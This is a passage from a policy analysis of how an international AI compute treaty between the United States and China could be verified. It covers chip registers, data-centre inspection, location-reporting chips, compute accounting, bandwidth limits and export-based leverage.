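|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Could begin now with declarations and sales records | Records from Chinese factories and owners | Count foreign chips as they leave the factory |
| Data-centre inspection | Could begin now | Entry to buildings, and permission to count chips and install cameras | Look for large sites from space |
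| Chips that report their location | Needs better protection against tampering | Use of the feature in chips on Chinese soil | Build it into new foreign chips |
| Monitoring of power use | Shows the size of a site, but is a poor guide to what its chips are doing | Meters inside the site, and preferably temporary access to code | Estimate power use from cooling equipment |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could begin now, and has strong precedents | Access to staff and protection from reprisals | Question people who have left China |

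A chip register has to be more complete to enforce a low compute ceiling than a high one. If China declared 99% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates it has domestically, 18,000 would remain undeclared. Those could reach the treaty draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 hours, but would need more than four years to reach 10^27.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Several clusters of about 5,000 chips, each too small to attract much attention, might together complete a forbidden training run. Export controls make tracking easier by reducing the number of countries with many chips, so fewer governments have to cooperate, but China's would still have to.

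Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to learn what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe what they call compute accounting, in which a data centre records its work and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million. If inspectors could confirm that a fifth of the site's work was harmless, they would know that the site had not completed such a run that year. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 700,000 chip-hours, they would have to confirm more than 99.9%. Unexplained hours at different sites also have to be counted together.

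Confirming even a fifth is difficult. Inspectors could repeat some of the declared work and compare the results, but the code may be secret, so they would need a data centre that both governments trusted, and none exists. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could check the work without revealing its contents. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

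A simpler method limits how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. The group could still answer users' questions, since text requires little data, but it could not efficiently exchange with other groups the much larger updates needed to train a model together. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. The method would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to code, but inspectors would have to enter the building to check the cables.

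A coalition can find large data centres from abroad and track the chips it sells, but it needs China's help to count Chinese-made chips reliably, check what they are used for, and interview researchers who still live in China. From satellite images, for example, Cottier and Bye could give only a wide range for the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre, and they could not tell whether its chips were training a forbidden model or recommending videos.

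China would want the same access to American data centres, which Washington would find hard to accept. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that even talks on AI would probably lead to theft of intellectual property, and inspectors would get much closer to companies' secrets than diplomats do. Methods that check compliance with a limit without exposing code would therefore make an agreement easier for both governments, but most still need years of research.

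Chokepoints could help the United States gain access to Chinese data centres. It could supply new chips only to data centres that China opened to inspection, and require each chip to report its location. If China stopped the inspections, deliveries would stop too. In exchange for chips, the United States would get something outsiders can observe instead of a promise about safety. The Chinese government would be hard to persuade. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20 chip. The arrangement would also leave Chinese-made chips unmonitored unless China agreed to include them.
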